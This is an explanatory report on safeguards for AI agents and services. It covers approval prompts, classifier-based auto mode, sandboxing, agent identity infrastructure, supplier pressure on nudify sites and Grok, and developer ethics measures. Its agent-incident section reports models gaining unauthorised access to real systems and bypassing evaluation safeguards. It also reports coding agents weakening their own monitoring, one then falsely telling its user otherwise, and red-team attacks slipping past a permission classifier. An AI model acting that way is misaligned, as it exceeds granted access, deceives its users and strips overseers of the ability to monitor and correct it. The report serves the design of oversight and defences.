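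Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

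The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, the true catch rate would have to be several times higher than the measured one for step-by-step approval to look like a strong safeguard.

Many requests are also hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and the request was uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

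People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than safety, since there are many reasonable ways to write a program. Still, users who are asked to approve a plan can at least see what the steps are for.

### What changes with experience

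Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent to around 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

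Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which mostly serves to improve the work. Interrupting also comes too late for some actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

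Reviewers of finished code also grow more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source software. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between people's first reviews and their last.

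The agents may have improved, in which case approving their changes more often would be sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they can't rule this out. But the rise in approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and the reviewers who became more lenient also had the largest drop in comments, which both count against this explanation. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same repositories over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

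Code review also misses actions that an approval request would show. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent can delete a file or send data somewhere during its work and leave no trace in the code it hands over.

### Letting a classifier approve

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team users of Claude Code. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

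The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 percent. People blocked only six of those it let through. Having a person check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Evidence from ordinary use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

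The classifier still missed some attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built to find its weaknesses: 12 percent before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterwards. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded what a deliberately ambiguous request allowed.

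Auto mode also has to be compared with how people were using Claude Code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Since many people keep the default, the new default will probably add some checking to sessions that would otherwise have had none.

### Limiting the environment in advance

Approval by a person or a classifier makes a dangerous action less likely, while a sandbox limits how much damage the action can do if it goes ahead.

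Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox for Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent change files only in its project folder. Network traffic has to pass through a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved addresses and asks the user about new ones. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts.

Limits on network access and file access are both necessary. An agent with open network access could send out any password file it can read, and an agent that can change files anywhere could alter the system that restricts its network access.

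Credentials can also stay outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the agent gets a limited credential for submitting code. A separate service checks that the code is going to the right place, and only then attaches the user's real credential. Because the agent never holds the real credential, it can't leak it through an attack, a mistake or a user's carelessness.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84 percent. If people pay less attention as requests repeat, they will probably review the remaining ones more closely. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

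The right limits also depend on who is using the agent. A programmer can often judge whether a command is safe, but an office worker usually can't. Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Cowork, therefore runs code inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files). The machine can access only folders the user chooses, and one setting lets the agent read and change files but not delete them.

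A sandbox doesn't protect the data and systems an agent needs for its task. The invoice agent has to read invoices and reach the bank, so it can still misuse both. Anthropic's documentation warns that any setup with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read.

### When the limits are too tight

An agent confined to a temporary space on a remote server can do little damage, but it also can't tidy the files on someone's laptop. Someone has to configure each new ability, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". The accountancy firm, for example, has to extend the agent's permissions for every new bank, file type or supplier.

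Constant approval requests also take up time because, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes, users can't start a large task and walk away. Some respond by switching off every check. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent requests were pushing its engineers to do the same. A strict limit that people find unbearable can therefore leave them less protected than a looser one they would have kept.

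Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. The security software that companies use to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. If the invoice agent starts drafting odd payments at 9 a.m., a log read at 5 p.m. will help the investigation but come too late to stop the payments.

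### Agents outside their limits in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed cases in 2026 of their agents doing things they were not supposed to do. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company ran the test environments and had mistakenly left internet access on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

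Anthropic has since asked outside testers to adopt several layers of protection. Cybersecurity tests should have no internet access by default, and the keys used to access the model should stay outside the test environment. Testers should verify the sandbox before each evaluation, monitor the model continuously, and be able to end a run. The instructions should also state what is off limits. With these layers, one wrong network setting would no longer be enough to cause an incident.

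Anthropic tightened restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations in October, after finding further cases on real websites. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restrictions will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Restricting access makes the tests safer but less realistic, because many customers' agents use the live internet.

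OpenAI disclosed that month that two agents doing internal coding work had weakened the systems meant to detect misbehaviour after interpreting routine instructions as permission, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. One of them later wrongly told its user that it had not. OpenAI says it can't yet explain the behaviour, but the agents were able to change the monitoring of their own work. The false answer is a good reason to keep logs that don't depend on the agent's own account.

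OpenAI also found a wider gap in its monitoring, which did not automatically extend to other jobs that an agent started. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to require a documented case that monitoring is adequate for every category of job, and to automatically shut down any that fall short.

### Shared infrastructure for agents

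A company can control its own invoice agent, but that agent also deals with banks, suppliers and perhaps the suppliers' agents, which the company doesn't control. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems for these dealings. In their analogy, training an agent to behave well is like training a driver, and shared infrastructure is like traffic lights and roundabouts.

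| Proposal | What it would do | Nearest existing tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Link an agent to a person or company that answers for it | Account logins | Some accounts identify only a pseudonym |
| Certification | Verify claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use | Company audits | Users can modify an agent after the audit |
| Agent ID | Identify one running copy of an agent | Access tokens | Each token works for a single service |
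| Agent channel | Separate agents' traffic from people's | Interfaces built for agents | Agents may use the human route instead |
| Oversight layer | Flag risky actions and let someone intervene | Approval requests and classifiers | People ignore frequent warnings |
| Rollback | Undo an agent's actions | Banks' reversal of fraudulent payments | Some harm can't be undone |

They also propose ways for agents to communicate, make binding commitments and report incidents. Incident reports would be especially useful for agents that people run on their own computers, which no provider monitors. A bank's agent could report a suspicious payment request even if nobody monitored the agent that sent it.

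OAuth, a widely used standard, already provides some of the groundwork. It lets people give software limited access to an account without handing over their password. It usually shows whose account an agent is using, but it can't connect the agent's activity at a bank with its activity at a supplier, or identify the smaller agents that the agent has created. An agent ID that passed to those smaller agents could help close gaps like the one OpenAI found.

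The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a newer protocol that Anthropic introduced, links agents to outside tools and data. A security test commissioned by Anthropic shows that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both use MCP tools. A2A, another newer protocol, lets agents communicate with each other. Google introduced it in 2025 with a number of large companies as partners.

Neither kind of connection shows whose agent is at the other end or whether to trust it. Cowork gives each session a limited token that can be cancelled without affecting the user's login, but this works only within one product. Anthropic still describes agent identity across different companies' products as an open question, including whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions.

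Adoption should be easiest for tools that help a company even if nobody else has them, such as oversight layers and rollback systems. An agent ID is useless until other parties recognise it, though large platforms could speed up adoption by requiring IDs. Platforms could also slow the adoption of controls that cost them money, such as one that lets users stop agents from viewing advertisements.

Certificates can mislead people if nobody checks the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

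Identification reduces privacy, which could expose whistleblowers or help attackers choose whose agent to target. A trusted intermediary could limit this by holding the user's name and revealing it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The stationery supplier would then know that somebody is responsible for the agent without learning who.

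Reversing a payment also moves the cost of a mistake to someone else. If the firm could reverse any payment its agent made, the bookkeeper would have less reason to check the agent's payments, and the supplier might wait before sending the goods. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from insurance and making a user who wants a payment reversed bear part of the loss.

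## App stores, payment firms, hosting companies and networks

An AI service also depends on firms that had no part in building its model. Hosting companies keep its website online, payment firms process its customers' cards, and app stores and search engines bring it new users. Much of the evidence on what happens when such firms withdraw comes from "nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph of a real person, usually a woman, into a sexual image without her consent. Nudify services typically run on open-weight image models that developers cannot recall, so the firms best placed to restrict these services are their other suppliers.

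### What nudify services depend on

*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, has the largest recent count of websites where users can upload a photograph of someone and get a sexualised image back. It identified 181 of these sites in March 2026, which together had over 40 million unique visitors a month. Lakatos, an investigative researcher, reviewed 85 such sites in July 2025 and also recorded how users signed in.

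| Dependency | What the two counts found | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | Cloudflare on 104 of 181 sites, Vercel on 28 | The site can go down until its operator finds a replacement |
| Domain registration | Namecheap for 65 of 181 sites | The operator has to move the address or get a new one |
| Sign-in | Google on 53 of 85 sites | Users have to create a separate account |
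| Card payment | Square named on 39 of 181 sites, PayPal on 20 | Customers need another way to pay |
| Search engines | 25 percent of visits to the ten busiest sites | New users have more trouble finding the site |
| Social media links | 3.6 percent of those visits | Fewer people come across the site by chance |
| Display advertising | 2.7 percent of those visits | As above |

ISD found no sign that the hosting and payment companies knew what they were supporting. The payment figures are weak, because a site can show a card company's logo without having an account there. When ISD examined 28 of the sites closely, it found card payments passing through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a card company to recognise the merchant.

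More than half of the visits to the ten busiest nudify sites were made directly, so removing the sites from search results would do more to keep new users away than to stop existing ones. The three largest search engines in Britain all returned links to nudify tools on the first page of results, but all six chatbots tested refused to list them when ISD asked.

Among the 28 sites, ISD also found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an owner. If a supplier removes one address, visitors may just move to another in the same group.

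Reliable figures on earnings are scarce. One site says it has paid over $2.6 million to people who referred customers, at up to 40 percent of what those customers spent. If so, the customers spent at least $6.5 million.

### App stores and advertising

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. The apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million, of which the stores take a cut. Some people probably downloaded them for other purposes, since a general photo editor can also undress people.

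Both stores removed most of the apps, but ISD still found many in March by searching for common terms. In April the Tech Transparency Project reported that the stores' search and advertising led people to such apps. Apple then removed 15 more and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Many had age ratings that let children download them. An age signal from the phone can't fix this problem if the app's rating is wrong.

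By June, ISD's searches found nothing. The stores had evidently acted against apps that advertised themselves as nudifiers, but only after outsiders repeatedly reported them. Face-swap and clothes-changing apps that people can misuse in the same way are harder to find by keyword.

Meta prohibits ads for nudify tools, yet Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found more than 25,000 of them on Meta's platforms in 2025. Visits to ten leading nudify sites rose by 4 percent in the six months to October 2025.

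### What happened when suppliers withdrew

MrDeepfakes, a deepfake pornography site with over 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025. Its operators blamed lost data and a "critical service provider" that had withdrawn permanently, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined three other sites that host such images. They forecast each site's weekly activity from a mix of its ordinary pornography forums that had closely tracked the deepfake forum in the past. After the shutdown, one site had 737 more deepfake posts a week than forecast, and the second had 103 more posts of AI-generated pornography. The request board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, had about 3,300 more posts, and 86 percent of the threads sampled from it began with a request for a fake sexual image.

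Migration from MrDeepfakes can't explain most of the increase. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, which is less than a fifth of the rise at the first site alone. That rise also began in March, before the shutdown. In the same period, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro can't separate its effects from those of the shutdown. Better image generators could also have caused much of the growth, since they would affect deepfake forums more than ordinary ones. The study does show that losing a large site did not visibly reduce activity on the three others.

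Withdrawing service can still badly damage its target. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, suffered a very large disruption after Cloudflare and other network companies dropped it in 2022. The forum's users went to Telegram and to its old web addresses, while a rival forum saw no significant change.

ISD concludes that a few infrastructure companies could disrupt a large share of nudify sites, but that operators can quickly switch providers. A company acting alone mostly just delays them, but several could keep a site from returning if they continued to act together.

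### Grok before and after the restrictions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking it in public replies to undress women in photographs the women had posted, and it often complied.

Three estimates describe the peak:

- Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day.
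- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, estimated 3 million in 11 days, or about 11,400 an hour. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that around 23,000 of them were of children.
- AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire," according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

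None of these figures counts only images made without consent, though many of the requests were plainly about strangers.

Several countries banned Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the penalties X could face, including a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, a court can order payment firms and advertisers to leave a platform, or internet providers to block it.

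xAI first limited image generation to paying subscribers, on January 9. This reduced the number of people who could make the images but left the feature on sale. On January 14 X went further. It blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing everywhere, and blocked newly generated images of that kind only where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

Nobody seems to have published a count of Grok's images after January 14 that can be compared with the earlier counts. The closest substitute is ISD's count of over 428,000 requests, posted between November and the start of April, for Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Users posted around 380,000 of these from November through January, about 33,000 in February and about 15,000 in March.

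ISD says Grok appears to have stopped fulfilling the requests, which would make this one of the clearest successes in this section. But most of the requests came before January 12, so they were already falling before the second restriction. Fading publicity and the charge for access may explain part of the drop. Sexualised images from December were still on X in late March, and the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images after X restricted the feature.

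Grok was easier to restrict than most nudify services because one group of companies ran both the model and the network where people shared its images, and that group had a large legitimate business to lose. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

### How payment firms changed Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image models and small add-on files that teach a model a particular style or face. Someone with an add-on for a real person can make pictures of that person on their own computer, where no service can refuse the request.

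Journalists had criticised Civitai over deepfakes since 2023, but pressure from its payment company got faster results. In April 2025 the site banned several kinds of sexual content, including some that depicted no real person, and stopped users from earning money with real people's likenesses, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The payment company was not satisfied and cut off card payments in May.

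Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) then announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. It said the removal was required to continue talks with new payment partners and had to be finished that week. Civitai later opened a separate version without sexual content, where customers could pay by card again.

Users had started copying the models before the ban took effect. They uploaded more than 5,000 of them to the model host Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

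*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. The researchers collected 23,947 listings for image models that broke the rules of at least one major model-sharing site. The day after Civitai tightened its policy in April 2025, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site with no published content rules. That archive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed. Not all of them make deepfakes, because the study also covers violence, copyright infringement and sexual images of fictional characters.

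The ban still made these models harder to find and sell on the best-known site. Tensor.Art, another model-sharing site, restricted pornography and celebrity likenesses in July 2025 under the same pressure from payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). But payment firms can't put this pressure on an archive that charges nothing, or control copies people have already downloaded.

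### Blocking on a network

Network operators can also block AI traffic for people who don't want it. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI companies) by default for new customers, who can choose to let them in. More than a million customers had already turned on an optional block. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Crawlers can ignore that file, but Cloudflare can refuse to deliver the page.

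But companies can disguise their crawlers. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of sending 3 to 6 million requests a day disguised as traffic from an ordinary browser, on top of 20 to 25 million from its declared crawler. On those figures, 11 to 23 percent of Perplexity's requests were disguised. Perplexity disputed the accusation and said Cloudflare had attributed other companies' traffic to it.

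Schools have narrower control. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. A district can enforce such a rule by blocking chatbots on its own network, on the laptops it lends and in the accounts it provides. The rule works on a pupil's own phone or a home computer only if pupils and parents follow it. It is too early to know how either policy has affected pupils' use of AI or their learning.

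### Should these firms police use at all?

Cloudflare blocks crawlers on behalf of its customers, the website owners. Dropping a nudify site means acting against a customer, and many people think infrastructure and payment companies should not judge what their customers do.

Their best argument is that these companies can't target harmful content precisely. A card company deals with a merchant and can't inspect each image the merchant sells, so it tends to demand rules for whole categories. Civitai had to remove a harmless portrait of an actor along with the models people used for abuse. Fansly, where people sell access to their own photographs and videos, effectively banned costumed animal characters because payment firms had classed some of that content as simulated bestiality, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*. 404 Media also reported that the payment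 company Stripe cut off WishTender, a gift-list site that is popular with sex workers but doesn't allow nudity.

These decisions often come with little notice and no obvious way to appeal. Civitai had days to comply and did not name the payment company. The people whose models disappeared had no direct dealings with that company, so they had little way to ask it to reconsider. A court would have to give reasons for banning the same material.

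Supporters of intervention can point out that nudify operators will not police themselves and authorities have trouble reaching them. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, and none was registered in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership. A woman whose classmate has used one of these sites on her photo may have no realistic way to sue the owner, but a hosting company can take the site offline the same day. Britain made supplying nudification tools a crime in April 2026, which weakens the claim that companies cutting off these sites would be suppressing lawful speech.

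Payment firms already refuse some lawful customers while serving sites that harm people. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, nearly a quarter of workers and businesses in the industry said Stripe had banned them. Yet Stripe was processing payments for AI sites that people used to make sexual images without consent, according to 404 Media.

Cutting off a whole service does more harm when the service has more legitimate uses. A site that exists only to undress people in photos has almost no legitimate uses, so even a hosting company that must cut off the whole site or nothing can stop the abuse without blocking much else. For Civitai and general photo editors, which have many innocent users, the firm closest to the content should act first because it can remove one model or app and leave the rest.

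British law can involve the other firms without leaving the judgement to them. Ofcom has to persuade a court that an order against a platform's suppliers is proportionate and would prevent significant harm. Going to court is slower than a call from a card company, and a nudify operator may have changed its address by the time the court rules. The Act that provides for these orders does not fully cover app stores, so Apple and Google still mostly decide whether to remove an app from sale.

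## Measures aimed at developers' attitudes

Ethics codes, training, professional norms and public pledges work through the judgement of the people who decide what to build. They therefore work earlier than restrictions by app stores, hosting companies and payment firms, which can restrict an AI product only once it exists.

An ethics code sets out principles for a profession. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, adopted one in 1972 and revised it in 2018. Training teaches developers to recognise problems, such as a dataset that leaves out part of the population. A professional norm is something colleagues expect of one another whether or not a rule requires it. For example, *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* (Warden, 2026) proposes that every software project have a single owner, usually the technical lead, who can veto decisions that affect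 safety. A public pledge is a company's promise about its own conduct, usually with no penalty for breaking it.

The best argument for these measures is that no rule covers every decision. A law about defaults might not have specified the size of each button in Anthropic's Claude pop-up about training, but a designer who cared about consent could have made the buttons equal. Codes and courses are also cheap, and a profession can adopt them without waiting for a legislature. They also reach the people who build the controls, such as the engineer who decides what an agent's credentials allow.

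### Testing an ethics code

The ACM says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code changes what developers say they would do. They gave 11 dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them the code. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma.

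This result doesn't prove that ethics codes are useless. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that reminder. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually have failed to detect a difference of 10 percentage points on a single dilemma. Some dilemmas also left little room for improvement. In one, 88 of the 105 professionals said they would stay late at work rather than copy company data onto a personal drive. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

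Knowing about a real scandal was more closely linked to students' answers. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen case, in which software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would build such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but training based on real cases is worth testing. However, some Volkswagen engineers did raise objections with their managers, and the company sold the cars anyway.

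### Ethics staff inside companies

Some technology companies employ people whose job is to raise objections like these. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Other employees were mostly friendly to the ethics staff and said they were happy to help. But product teams had launch dates to meet, and the ethics staff usually had no authority to delay a launch. Companies judged employees by figures such as revenue or monthly users, which ethics work rarely improved in a way anyone could prove. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff needed to persuade people.

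Persuasion sometimes worked. One interviewee avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Others had good experiences when a team consulted them early in the design. But the outcome depended heavily on who was on the team. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined to talk, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the interviews may not be typical.

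A much larger body of research describes the same problem. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Awareness of ethical problems has grown, and companies have created specialist jobs for work that used to depend on volunteers. Yet more than 120 of the studies report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 report that even the staff responsible for it often lack the necessary expertise. In one study, many developers ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant.

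Training might fix that last problem, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, and most relied on interviews. Interviews are good evidence of what staff experience, but much weaker evidence of whether a course changes the products people build.

Law seems to shape attitudes as well. Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness among European developers, who often mentioned EU regulation. In all four surveys that compared concerns, developers ranked privacy first, probably because privacy law already affected their work. Ethics staff also cite existing and expected regulation when they ask for funding, and many studies describe this as a powerful argument.

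### Public pledges

Pledges come from executives, who have the authority that ethics staff lack. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

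These scores don't show how much the pledge changed companies' behavior. Every company met the requirement to report what its models can do, but this reporting also advertises the models. Companies that made no image or audio models automatically passed the questions about marking AI-made content. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, but a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed.

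At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies made stronger promises. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company considers intolerable and how it will respond to them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the intolerable level. Eight of the 20 had failed to publish a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

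The published frameworks commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54 percent, so stricter commitments are possible. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. The scores describe the documents rather than what companies do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that no standardised external audits existed to check compliance.

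Some companies have also weakened or withdrawn safety pledges. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). By July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's C+ was the highest overall grade among the nine companies in the index. The grades average seven reviewers' judgements and partly reward public statements of attitude, such as endorsing a statement on superintelligence. The weakened pledges are firmer evidence of developers' attitudes than the grades are, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

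Competition seems to explain much of the retreat. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A company that pauses alone takes on all the disadvantages of pausing while its rivals keep working. A pledge that the company can rewrite doesn't oblige it to pause, though it may still choose to.

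California has given these promises some legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The threat of fines makes a clear promise more valuable to the public but also gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

### Careful programmers or safer languages

No study seems to have directly compared ethics training for AI developers with tools that limit what they can do. The closest comparison comes from software security, where the industry spent decades telling programmers to avoid certain errors before some companies adopted tools that prevent them.

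A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for some data, or uses memory it has already released. Attackers can exploit such errors to take control of a device. In C and C++, two older programming languages, avoiding them is largely the programmer's job. For example, a programmer might notice that a program never releases some memory and add a line to release it. If a colleague's code elsewhere still uses that memory, her change creates a security flaw there, even though she didn't edit that code.

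Being careful isn't enough to prevent this. If a program has 1,000 places where such a mistake is possible, and programmers get each one right 99.9 percent of the time, there is still a 63 percent chance of at least one mistake.

Rust, a newer language, makes most of these errors impossible. Its compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program, checks which part of the code owns each piece of memory and rejects code that breaks the rules. Google has increasingly used Rust and other memory-safe languages for new Android code. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and that the number of these errors also fell. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, put the share below 20 percent in 2025.

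Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million. People have had longer to find flaws in the older code, so the real gap may be smaller. But even if another 49 were hidden in the Rust code, the rate would be 10 per million, a hundredth of the C and C++ rate. Many Android programmers write both Rust and C++, so the difference is unlikely to come from how much they care about security.

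Google's security engineers argue that the security of software depends largely on the developer ecosystem, meaning the languages, libraries and tools that programmers use. *Safe Coding* (2025) traces many persistent flaws to programmers who unknowingly break the conditions under which a tool is safe. For example, an attacker can type a database command into a form on a website, and a badly written program will run it. Google's internal database tools prevent this by accepting only a special kind of text that programmers have to build from trusted pieces, so code that pastes in a visitor's words fails before anyone can use it.

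The engineers say such attacks on databases have essentially stopped being a problem in Google's internal code. A related flaw, which lets attackers run code in a visitor's browser, used to turn up tens of times a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. The yearly total is now in the low single digits across all the applications built with the safer tools.

This evidence comes from one company and from people who helped design the approach, and Google didn't run a trial comparing training with tools. But the improvements are very large, and they came after years in which training and later checks had failed to eliminate the same errors.

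Training still has a role. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some checks because an operating system has to work directly with hardware. The one potential vulnerability came from such a section, and Google is preparing a course for programmers who write unsafe code. With Rust, programmers need to be this vigilant in only a small part of the code.

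### How much carries over to AI

The comparison works best for rules that a machine can check. Whether a program uses memory it has released is a yes-or-no question, regardless of the program's purpose. Whether an invoice agent is paying an account already on file is a similar question, so the agent's permissions can limit it to those accounts without relying on anyone's attitude.

Harmful uses of AI are usually harder to specify, since defenders and attackers can make identical requests. Fairness is harder still, because people disagree about what it means. When one of the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues recommended tools for comparing a model's results across demographic groups, engineers asked whether they should aim for 80 percent or 85 percent. Such questions often had no clear answer. Software can enforce a target, but someone has to use judgement to choose it, and ethics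 training is supposed to improve that judgement.

Motives differ too. A programmer who makes a memory error usually wants the compiler to catch it, while someone seeking a dangerous answer from a chatbot wants the safeguard to fail and may try many ways around it. Google's results are therefore good evidence for using tools to prevent developers' mistakes, but weak evidence about stopping deliberate misuse.

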